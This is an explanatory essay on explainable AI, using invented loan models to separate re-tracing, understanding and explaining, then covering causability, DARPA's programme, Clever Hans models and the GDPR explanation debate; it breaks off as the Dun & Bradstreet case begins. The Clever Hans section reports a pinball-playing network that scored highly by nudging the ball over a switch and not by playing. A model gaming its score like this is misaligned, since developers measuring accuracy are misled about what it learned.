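# Explainable AI and the question of why a model made a decision: re-tracing, understanding and explaining

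## What it means to ask why a model decided as it did

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that looks for ways to explain why computer programs produce the outputs they do. It deals mostly with programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's instructions, because even the people who built them may not readily know why they produced a particular output. Banks use such programs to judge loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. People affected by the results tend to ask why, but they can mean several different things by the question, and answering each takes quite different work.

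A refused loan is the usual example, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, opens with one. The applicant wants to know why she was refused, whether the decision was fair, and what would change it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that she earns 30,000 a year, owes 14,000 and has lived at her address for one year.

### A written rule and a learned model

A bank might use a rule, written by an employee, to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their yearly income. If an applicant's debts come to about 47 per cent, the bank refuses her. Anyone can check the calculation and see that she would have passed with debts of 12,000. Anyone who thinks the 40 per cent limit is harsh can ask the employee about it.

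A learned model's rule comes from data rather than from a programmer. Engineers collect records of past loans that show whether each borrower repaid, and a training program adjusts a set of numbers, the model's *parameters*, until the model's outputs fit those records well. The parameters hold everything the model learned from the data. The facts about a new case (income, debts, years at the address) are the *input*. The model's output for one input, here a refusal, is a *decision*.

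A very small model of this kind might compute the following, with income and debts in tens of thousands:

score = 1.0 × income − 2.0 × debts + 0.3 × years at address

and approve anyone who scores 1 or more. The applicant scores 3.0 − 2.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the model's output is a refusal.

Many models are much larger. A *neural network* consists of layers of weighted sums like this one, with a simple non-linear step after each, and each layer's results are the input to the next. The numbers the network computes as it runs are its *activations*, which change with every input, unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training. A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots, is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text. It can have many billions of parameters, and its "decision" may be an answer several paragraphs long.

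### Black boxes, and explanations of them

People call a model a *black box* when they cannot follow its workings, whether because it is secret or because it is too complex. The three-term score above is a black box to the applicant only because the bank keeps it secret, so publishing it would solve the problem. Publishing a complex model helps much less. Sheh and Monteath (2026) note in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that one could print out all of a network's parameters and activations, but that for anything beyond a trivial problem, nobody could understand the printout or use it efficiently. A legal right to see such a model would let experts start work, but it would do little to help the applicant understand the decision.

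An explanation of a black box needs to be checked against the box. A *faithful* explanation matches what actually produced the output, while a *plausible* one sounds right to its audience, whether or not it is faithful. If a clerk tells the applicant that she was rejected because of a missed credit-card payment, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, since the model has no input for missed payments. Sheh and Monteath compare the problem to fitting a curve. Infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points, and infinitely many explanations agree with any finite set of decisions. They say that only one of those explanations matches the process behind the decisions, which is too strong, because a person can describe the same process truthfully in more or less detail. Still, agreement with the decisions seen so far is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

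How much it matters that an explanation is true depends on what the listener will do next. Sheh and Monteath would let a service robot give its user an acceptable story instead of the true one, provided the story fits the robot's behaviour wherever the user is likely to see it. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they insist that the explanation describe the real process. A loan applicant who plans to reapply seems closer to the investigator than to the robot's user, because the clerk's story would lead her to fix the wrong thing.

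Explanations also differ in how much they cover. "Your debts took 2.8 points off your score" explains one decision, while "Every 10,000 of debt cancels out 20,000 of income" describes the whole model and holds for everyone. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the common labels, *local* for an explanation of a single input and *global* for one that covers many. With the small score, a person can read both kinds off the formula. Engineers sometimes choose a model because it can be read this way, which is called interpretability by design. For a large network, they more often use *after-the-fact* ("post-hoc") explanation, in which a separate method produces an account once the model exists. Any such account has to leave things out. Mattioli and colleagues observe that the full model together with its training data might count as a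 complete explanation, but no person could take it in, and any explanation a person can take in will be only approximately correct.

Researchers have not agreed on the meanings of the field's two main terms, interpretability and explainability. Zhong finds that some writers treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some treat explainability as a precondition of interpretability, and others use the words interchangeably. The terms are more useful with distinct meanings. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a model works from the model itself. *Explainability* is the degree to which they can get answers, by any method, to why-questions about its decisions. A large network might be barely interpretable but still fairly explainable, given a good enough after-the-fact method.

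### Four questions in one word

When the applicant asks why the bank refused her, she could be asking any of these:

1. *Which computation gave this output?* The model computed 3.0 − 2.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, and 0.5 is less than 1.
2. *Which difference in the input would have changed it?* Debts of 11,500 would have been enough. So would an income of 35,000, or two more years at the same address.
3. *Why did training produce a model that works this way?* Perhaps the people in the bank's old records who stayed long at one address repaid more often, and training turned that pattern into the parameter 0.3.
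4. *Was the decision right?* That depends on whether the inputs were correct, whether she would have repaid, and whether a bank may fairly count years at an address at all. None of the arithmetic settles it.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen illustrates this ambiguity with an example adapted from Aristotle. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is impudent if the father is wondering who is coming to dinner, but it is what he needs if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit. The wording of the question is the same in both cases, but a different kind of factor would answer it. Similarly, a loan applicant who is told "your score was 0.5" may reasonably feel that the reply doesn't answer their question.

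Sheh and Monteath complain that the XAI literature has largely forgotten Question 3. They give the case of an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Knowing which parts of the image led to the mistake is useful, but the people in charge will also want to know how training led to it, because that may suggest where else the system will go wrong. A "why" question can mean "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that Tim Miller (2017) reports in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophy and psychology have to offer the field. Physics alone explains why planets are round, while ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to be. The parameter 0.3 is more like the planet, since no one picked it for a purpose. But somebody did pick the records and the goal of training, so we can also ask what those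 choices were for.

The applicant doesn't need an answer to question 3 if she only wants the loan. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Peter Lipton (1990) defended the view that to explain something is to give its cause. One advantage he saw in this view is that a person can know a cause without knowing what caused it. Otherwise we could never explain anything, because each cause would first need its own explanation. The applicant can know that the model rejected her because of her debts without knowing why training gave debts so much weight.

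Question 2 has a different problem, which is that it has too many answers. Her debts, income or address could each be given as the answer, and Mattioli and colleagues point out that one can always produce arbitrarily many such alternatives. Van Fraassen quotes Norwood Russell Hanson on a death in a road accident. The physician attributes it to haemorrhage, the barrister to a negligent driver, the carriage-builder to a faulty brake block and the town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. Van Fraassen argues that in a sense these answers do not combine into a single full explanation, because the planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines the shrubbery gone, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. "Lower debts would have got you the loan" likewise holds her income fixed. Choosing among such answers requires knowing more about the question.

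### Rather than what?

A why-question usually leaves the alternatives unstated, because the context normally makes them obvious. In van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", "because he was hungry" is a good answer if the asker wonders why Adam ate the apple rather than hand it back to Eve, but a poor one if the asker wonders why he ate it rather than some other fruit in the garden. On van Fraassen's account, the full form of a why-question is "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives called the contrast-class. A good answer favours P over the rest of X.

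Van Fraassen concluded from this that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have no why-questions, and so no explanations. It would have only the information anyone could need to answer a why-question. He therefore thought it a mistake to suppose that such a being would have the complete explanation of an event, of which humans grasp only fragments. The same distinction between information and explanation applies to the printout of parameters and activations.

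Lipton called the thing that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. His later paper *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to store food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why there is famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why there is famine in India rather than in other countries.

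Lipton also tried to say exactly what a contrastive answer must contain. David Lewis had proposed that it must cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him, and an invitation from Monash would not have caused him to go to Oxford. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton argued that the answer must cite an actual difference, meaning a cause of the fact with nothing corresponding to it on the side of the foil. He admitted that "corresponding" needed more work, and that he had no rule for cases with several differences at once.

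When a model sorts things into several categories, an explanation needs only the facts that distinguish its choice from the foil. Miller imagines a model that labels pictures of arthropods using a simple table, in which spiders have eight legs while beetles and flies have six, and beetles have two eyes while flies have five. If someone asks why the model labeled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, the answer is that the animal has six legs. If they ask why it chose beetle rather than fly, the answer is that the animal has two eyes, because beetles and flies have the same number of legs.

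Because the loan model has only two outputs, "Why refused rather than approved?" is nearly the same as question 2. A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the decision, and *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that contrastive and counterfactual explanations are harder to tell apart when a model has just two possible answers. The foil "approved" rules out many possible reasons, such as facts the applicant shares with successful applicants, but her debts, income and address could still explain the refusal.

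A more specific foil narrows down the explanation. Suppose her neighbour has the same income and debts, has lived next door for ten years, and got the loan with a score of 3.2. If she asks why the neighbour got the loan and she didn't, the only difference is their years at the address. Or suppose she asks why the same model approved her own application a year ago, with a score of 1.4, when she had just moved in and owed 8,000. Since then, the growth in her debts has taken 1.2 points off her score, and the extra year at the address has added 0.3. This is one of the cases Lipton left open, where two differences have opposite effects. When the score is a plain sum, it is easy to see which effect is larger. In a neural network it may not be, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others, and much of the work on explaining single decisions to people is an attempt to deal with this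 problem.

Miller takes the research to show that people ask only for contrastive explanations. He also discusses Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions concern a plain fact with no hidden foil. They say that curiosity usually prompts these questions and that a proper answer traces an unbroken causal chain. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that another philosopher, Ruben, thought traditional theories of explanation could handle contrasts well enough without a special theory. The dispute hardly matters for the refused applicant, because people mostly ask why when they expected something else, and she expected a loan. An auditor who wants to know whether the software ran correctly that day may have no foil in mind, and the unbroken chain is then the right thing to ask for.

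### Causes and justifying reasons

A good answer to the other three questions can be mistaken for an answer to question 4. Miller distinguishes the two by saying that a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made.

Suppose the applicant owes 1,400, but a clerk typed an extra zero. The explanation that the model refused her because the debts field held 14,000 is true and faithful. It also gives the right contrast, since with the correct figure she would have scored 3.02 and got the loan. But it doesn't justify the refusal, which was wrong even though every step from input to output was in order.

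A decision can also be justified by a reason the model did not use. Suppose the figures were right, but the applicant had lost her job the day before and could not have kept up the payments. Her job loss would be a good reason to refuse her, and the bank could defend the decision. But the model had no input for employment, so the job loss played no part in why it refused her.

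## How re-tracing, understanding and explaining differ

In 2018 Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist at the Medical University of Graz, wrote in German that explainable AI aims at *Nachvollziehbarkeit, Verständlichkeit und Erklärbarkeit*. The last two nouns translate easily as comprehensibility and explainability. The first is harder to translate because it has two meanings.

Langenscheidt's *German-English translation for "nachvollziehen"* gives "reconstruct", "re-enact (in one's mind)" and "understand" for the German verb. Someone who says *ich kann das nicht nachvollziehen* about a friend's decision usually means that it makes no sense to them, not that they have lost track of the steps. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to process personal data in a way that is *nachvollziehbar* for the person concerned. The parallel English text in GDPR-Text's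 *Artikel 5 DSGVO. Grundsätze für die Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten* uses the word "transparent". By contrast, the record-keeping rule in the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace how the systems functioned.

Experts use the German word in both ways too. In Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin*, a 2021 collection of expert comments, Holzinger describes *Nachvollziehbarkeit* as the possibility of answering how a result came about. He says European law requires this to be possible, though not instantly, and suggests automatic logging as one way to trace a system's errors. In the German white paper *Nachvollziehbare KI*, Samek and Schmid (2025) use the word for the whole goal. They call it "comprehensible AI" and say that explainability and interpretability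 both contribute to it.

### Two orders

Holzinger's English term is "re-trace". In *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) argued that the GDPR would not ban machine learning or require anyone to explain everything all the time, but that results must be "re-traceable on demand". In *Explainable AI Methods*, Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2022) wrote that the most successful methods are so complex that people find it difficult "to re-trace, to understand, and to interpret" a result.

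Re-tracing comes first in that sentence, as it does in the German of 2018. Both sentences are only lists, but they can also be read as a sequence in which someone recovers the model's steps, comes to understand the model by studying them, and can then explain the decision to others. Early AI programs did work roughly like this. They drew logical inferences from symbols that people could read, and Holzinger and colleagues note that the trace of those inferences became the basis for explanation. This works only if each step means something to the person reading it, as "Her debts are high, so refuse" does and one multiplication among billions in a neural network does not.

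In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) reverse the order: "Understanding and explaining are prerequisites for retraceability." They give no argument for this, but it makes sense if re-tracing means following a decision in one's own mind, which requires understanding the reasoning. It doesn't make sense if re-tracing means keeping a log, since a computer can do that with nobody looking. In *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, Holzinger (2021) puts re-tracing first again, writing of making results "retraceable, hence explainable".

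So the two orders probably don't reflect a change of mind about how models work. They fit the two meanings of the German word. Since English already has "understand" for one of them, it is clearer to keep "re-trace" for the other:

- *Re-tracing* is recording or repeating the steps by which a model produced a particular output.
- *Understanding* is a person's grasp of how a model works, which the person shows by predicting what the model would do if things were different.
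- *Explaining* is giving a person a true and usable answer to a why-question about a decision.

A machine can re-trace, but on these definitions only a person can understand a model, and explaining always needs somebody to explain to.

### One refusal, three achievements

A second invented loan model, slightly more complicated than the first, shows the difference. Its three inputs, each either 0 or 1, indicate whether the applicant has a good income, low debt, and a late payment on record.

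score = 10 × income + 10 × low debt + 20 × income × low debt − 15 × late payment

The model approves anyone who scores 20 or more. The third term adds 20 points only if the applicant has both a good income and low debt. One applicant has a good income, high debt and a late payment.

Re-tracing her refusal means writing out the sum: 10 + 0 + 0 − 15 = −5, which is below 20. Anyone with the formula and her inputs can do this and will get the same result.

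Understanding the model means knowing how it treats other applicants as well. There are only eight possible ones:

| Good income | Low debt | Late payment | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −15 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 | approve |

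The model approves people who have a good income and low debt, and refuses everyone else. A late payment costs 15 points but never changes a decision. It brings the best applicants down from 40 to 25, which is still enough to pass, and all the others fail even without one. A person who understands the model can also say when a late payment would matter. If the bank raised the pass mark to 30, a late payment would make the model refuse an applicant with a good income and low debt.

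Explaining the refusal means telling the applicant that the model refused her because of her debts and would have approved her with low debt, despite the late payment. This is hard to see in the trace because the only negative number there is the 15 points for the late payment. A reader who looks no further will wrongly blame the late payment. She was refused because she didn't get 30 points, 10 for low debt and 20 for the bonus, which the trace shows as two zeros.

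If an auditor instead asks why she scored −5 when another applicant with the same income and debts scored 10, the late payment is the only right answer. The two questions need different explanations even though the trace is the same.

### Having one without the others

A clerk with the formula on a card could work out every application by hand without wondering what the formula is for. He could re-trace the refusal perfectly, but he wouldn't know whether late payments ever matter, and he could offer the applicant only the calculation. Holzinger and colleagues would say that he doesn't understand, because on their account understanding requires both "recognizing, perceiving and reproducing" facts and grasping the context in which they appear.

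With a model this small, the gap between re-tracing and understanding is narrow. The clerk could work through all eight applicants and read the pattern off the table, so if he doesn't understand the model, he may just not have made the effort. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there would be more than a billion possible applicants. The clerk could still do the sum for any one of them, but he might have to do it for all of them to find out whether late payments ever matter. A fair test of understanding therefore has to use predictions that a person can make without simply running the model.

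Re-tracing is still useful, since a record of inputs and steps would be enough to catch the extra zero that a typist added to the debts in the earlier example. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) distinguishes traceability from explainability and suggests requiring at least traceability where full explainability isn't possible.

Suppose a loan officer has watched the model for years but has never seen the formula. She can tell at a glance which applications it will refuse, and she is nearly always right. When someone asks how she knows, she says that you get a feel for it. She can't re-trace the model's decisions, and her answer doesn't explain them to an applicant. If her predictions also hold up for unusual applicants, it seems fair to credit her with partial understanding. If they hold up only for ordinary ones, she has a habit that will fail when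 the bank moves the pass mark.

Holzinger and colleagues point out that we often assume human experts can explain their decisions, but that often they can't. They also describe an expert who could, up to a point. They asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis of alcoholic steatohepatitis, a liver inflammation, from tissue slides. He listed the findings he considered relevant, including fat in about 30 per cent of the tissue, swollen liver cells and slight scarring around the veins. Another pathologist could follow this easily. The paper is concerned with this kind of explanation, which doctors give each other in medical reports, rather than the kind a teacher gives a student or a scientist derives from laws.

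But nobody could recompute the diagnosis from the list. According to the paper, the findings have different weights and are causally related in ways the expert learned through training and experience. The list includes neither the weights nor the causal relations. The pathologist explained his diagnosis without re-tracing it, as people nearly always do, so nobody can check the list against the steps he actually took.

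In the third case, a persuasive adviser tells the applicant that the model refused her because of the late payment, and he can show her the 15 points on the printout. Convinced, she pays on time until the late payment drops off her record and applies again. She scores 10, and the model refuses her again. The adviser had the trace and gave an account she understood, but he did not explain the decision, because the account was false.

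In Science Media Center's collection, Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, similarly warns that after-the-fact explanations can differ from the true causes of a decision. She says they can also create unjustified trust and tempt people to approve decisions without scrutiny. Samek and Schmid add that methods which only relate a model's inputs to its outputs do not always accurately reflect how the model works, but are the only option when a company keeps its model closed.

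A true explanation doesn't require understanding, at least not from the person giving it. Suppose a second adviser knows nothing about the formula but is allowed to run the model. He could enter the application into the bank's software again with "low debt" ticked, see an approval, and tell the applicant that she would have been approved with low debt. His answer is true and she can act on it, yet he followed none of the model's internal steps and couldn't predict the next applicant's result.

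The clerk can re-trace, the loan officer can foresee and the second adviser can explain, but none of them can do what the other two do. Re-tracing, understanding and explaining are therefore separate achievements, and neither of Holzinger's orderings holds as a general rule. One can still help with another. Re-tracing a few of a small model's decisions soon leads to understanding it, and someone who understood the model would have caught the first adviser's mistake at once. But a bank that has logged every step still has to show that somebody understands the model and that applicants get true answers.

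### Other vocabularies

Other papers draw these distinctions differently, or hardly at all. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) notes that data scientists prefer "interpretability" while most policy documents use "explainability" for the same thing. It also reports that some practitioners use interpretability for explaining the whole model to an expert, and explainability for explaining a particular decision to an end user. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines interpretability as the ability to explain, or to provide meaning, in terms a human can understand. This definition leaves no term for the loan officer's unspoken understanding of the model.

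Grégoire Montavon, Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller distinguished interpretation from explanation more sharply in 2017, as Holzinger and colleagues report. An *interpretation* maps an abstract concept into a domain that a human expert can perceive and comprehend. An *explanation* is a collection of features from that domain that contributed to the decision in a given example. For instance, a network that recognises objects in pictures outputs a number for "dog", and researchers can search for the picture that makes this number as large as possible. That picture is an interpretation, which people can look at to help them understand what the network has learned. The pixels that led the network to label one particular photograph "dog" are an explanation.

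This sense of "explanation" involves neither a listener nor a contrast, which is a problem in the loan example. If a feature contributes only by adding or subtracting points, then income and the late payment contributed, but the debts did not, although they determined the outcome. Other ways of counting contributions give other results, and methods for explaining single decisions differ largely in how they count them.

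In 2016, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished several kinds of *transparency* in models. A model is transparent as a whole if a person can work through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time. It is transparent in its parts if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The training procedure can also be transparent, for instance if there is a proof that it will settle on a single solution. The loan formula is easily transparent as a whole, as would be any sum short enough for the clerk's card. This kind of transparency makes understanding possible but doesn't guarantee it, as the clerk's case shows.

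Holzinger and his colleagues also caution that "understanding" in explainable AI usually means a *functional* understanding, which describes a model's behaviour from the outside without trying to work out what happens inside. "It approves people with a good income and low debt" is a functional understanding of the loan model, and it is complete for decisions at the present pass mark. It counts as understanding because it supports correct predictions. It supports fewer than the formula does, because a person who knew only this rule couldn't say what would happen at a pass mark of 30. The rule is enough for an applicant, but an engineer who is about to change the model needs to know more.

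### Causability

The loan applicant's two advisers gave her accounts of similar length and clarity, but only one helped her. Holzinger and colleagues proposed the word *causability* for how well an explanation works. They defined it in 2019 as the extent to which an explanation helps an expert reach a specified level of causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, in a particular setting. They modelled the word on "usability", which engineers measure in much the same terms.

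They contrast causability with explainability, which they define in technical terms as highlighting the parts of a model or its representations that contributed to a result, regardless of how the user thinks. A screen that marked the late payment in red, as the only item that took points off, would provide explainability. Its causability would still be poor if the applicant came away believing that she only had to pay on time.

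Causability seems to belong to an explanation, a person and a situation together. The same doctor may learn a great deal from one explanation and nothing from another, and a statistician may learn from an explanation that confuses the doctor. Holzinger and colleagues call causability a property of a person and explainability a property of a system, which doesn't quite fit their own definition of causability.

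It is also unclear whether the causal understanding should be about the patient or the model. The paper's examples concern the patient: what a feature on a slide reveals about a disease, whether a treatment will work, whether the treatment cured someone. It warns that most learned models are not based on a causal model of such things. But even when a model has learned only correlations, its outputs have definite causes. Low debt leads to loan approval because of the formula, whether or not low debt makes anyone more likely to repay. A doctor could understand very well why the model raised an alarm and still be wrong about what is making the patient ill.

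*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) introduced the System Causability Scale to measure causability, adapting it from the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that John Brooke created in 1986. Users rate how strongly they agree with ten statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements include, for example, that the data included all relevant known causal factors, that users could change the level of detail, that they understood the explanations without support, that the explanations helped them to understand causality, and that they found no inconsistencies. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

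In one example, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from facts such as age, cholesterol, smoking and blood pressure. The doctor gave six statements a 5, one a 4 and three a 3, for a total of 43 and a score of 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2, and a user who is neutral about everything gives 0.6, so 0.86 is less impressive than it may look. One doctor's opinion of one tool is also little evidence of whether the scale works. Holzinger and colleagues note that adding up the ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the ratings only have an order and their spacing can't be assumed to be even.

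The causability scale's wording is another weakness. A person who ticks "strongly agree" for every item gives a perfect score of 1.0, whereas the same answers on Brooke's questionnaire, which mixes praise with complaints, score 50 out of 100.

More seriously, the scale measures what users think of an explanation, as its designers intended, and none of its ten statements tests whether the explanation is true. The applicant who believed the persuasive adviser could honestly report that she understood him, needed no help, found no inconsistencies and grasped the cause. A better test would be to show her another applicant with a good income, high debts and no late payment, and ask what the model would decide. She would wrongly predict approval.

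## Why explainability became a central topic

In 1976, long before lenders used neural networks, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to let rejected applicants demand the specific reasons. For decades lenders could comply without doing research, because they could read the reasons off their scoring rules. Explaining a model's decisions became a busy research field only in the second half of the 2010s. Several developments could explain this, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

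### Learned models in place of readable rules

Many AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s consisted of rules that experts had helped write. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, could answer "why?" by displaying the rule it was using. A neural network has no such rule to display. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years networks were the standard tool for recognising speech and translating text. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that success in machine learning had led to new applications in transport, medicine, finance and defence, and that these applications "cannot explain their decisions and actions to human users".

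Researchers were already training opaque neural networks in the late 1980s, and in 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published a survey of attempts to extract readable rules from them. Few people outside the field took an interest, since few decisions that affected them depended on a network. Demand for explanations grew once opaque models were doing work that mattered to those people.

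This is probably the most important cause, because without it people could still have found the reasons for a decision by reading the rule behind it, as they did before. It can't be the only cause, because people also ask for explanations of simple models that companies keep secret. The most important European court case on the subject may have concerned such a model.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the US Defense Department agency that funds risky long-term research, formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* quotes the programme's goal of helping end users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha's version is more careful. They wanted users to trust the systems *appropriately*, so an explanation that increases someone's trust in a bad model would count as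 a failure.

The programme researched how to train models that are easier to explain, how to present explanations to users, and the psychology of what makes an explanation work. Eleven teams developed systems for the first two, and a separate group worked on the psychology.

In his slides for a November 2017 update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, David Gunning, who managed the programme, listed what users would want to know. They would want to know why the machine did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it and how they can correct an error. The first two questions call for an explanation, and the second requires comparing what the machine did with an alternative. Knowing when a system will fail takes some understanding of how it works. The list doesn't include a record of the steps behind a decision, which an accident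 investigator would probably want first.

Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso used the term "explainable AI" and the abbreviation XAI before DARPA did, in a 2004 paper about a US Army training game. After a mission in the game, trainees could question the simulated soldiers about what they had done. DARPA later funded four years of research under the same name, which helped turn scattered work into a recognisable field.

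In 2021 Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed what had succeeded and failed in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. They reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that didn't. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were more useful when the system was wrong. Reading an explanation also took effort, which could make people do worse. The finding about users' preferences is the least informative, since people can prefer an explanation even if it is false or doesn't help them.

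DARPA can take only part of the credit for making explainability a central topic. Machine learning was already succeeding when the agency drew up its programme, and other researchers had published influential explanation methods before its teams began work in 2017. One of those methods, from a group based mainly in Berlin, led to the field's best-known warning about accurate models.

### Right for the wrong reasons

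Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to understand spoken questions and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that investigators found Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for models that rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data.

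*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to search for such models. The search starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes a model's score for an answer such as "horse" and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, working backwards layer by layer until every pixel has a share. This gives a heatmap of the pixels that counted for or against the answer.

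Each heatmap covers only one image, and a person can't compare thousands of them by eye. The researchers therefore added a second step, spectral relevance analysis, in which a program shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and sorts them into clusters by similarity. A person then looks at some examples from each cluster. If a model usually recognises horses by their outline but sometimes by something else, the two kinds of heatmap should end up in different clusters.

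They tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs, with a neural network and an older kind of classifier that uses statistics about small patches of an image. The two models recognised horses in the test photographs about equally well. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but many of the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted a bottom corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small line of text there, naming their source.

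When the researchers then removed the text from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Its test score had not revealed this reliance on the text, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and had the same text in the same place.

They found something similar in a neural network that had learned to play a video game of pinball. It scored very well but hardly played pinball. It moved the ball next to a switch worth many points, then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over it. On a real machine, this much shaking would have ended the turn.

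In these cases the output was "correct" by the developers' measure. The photographs with the text did show horses, and the pinball points did count. But the text in the corner caused the label "horse" without justifying it, which is again the difference between causes and justifying reasons. Developers who look only at accuracy can't see this difference, so they had their own reason to want explanations, whether or not customers asked for them.

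It is less clear how much the study shows about explanation methods. The heatmaps suggested that the classifier relied on the text, but the test with edited pictures confirmed it. Anyone who had thought of the text could have run that test without a heatmap, though with the heatmaps nobody had to think of it first. The study also doesn't show that complex models are the ones that rely on irrelevant cues, since the classifier that relied on the text was the older and simpler of the two.

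Members of the same group had already reported the horse photographs in 2016, early enough to have influenced the field's growth. But the discovery mostly persuaded people who build models, and outside the laboratories the pressure for explainability came from the law.

### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and the regulation has applied since May 2018. Its main provisions on automated decisions are:

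- Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation that obtains someone's personal data to tell that person about any automated decision-making, including "meaningful information about the logic involved".
- Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for the same information later.
- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.
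- Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and says that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

The word "explanation" appears in the recital but not in the articles. Recitals are the preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals don't create rights by themselves.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the law would in effect create such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how the input features relate to the model's predictions. The paper brought the phrase "right to explanation" to a wide audience of computer scientists, many of whom took the right to be settled law.

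In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, before it has made any decision, so they can only concern the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words and presumably means the same thing. The drafting history also supported this reading. The European Parliament had proposed including an explanation of the decision in the article on automated decisions, but the final text mentions it only in the recital. They concluded that the law gives people a more limited right to be informed, not a right to have a particular decision explained.

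Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it and must at least enable her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. The refused loan applicant could hardly contest the decision if all she knew was that the bank considers income, debts and late payments.

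The argument from drafting history is good, but for several years it was unclear which side was right. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, took up the question in a case about a mobile phone contract.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

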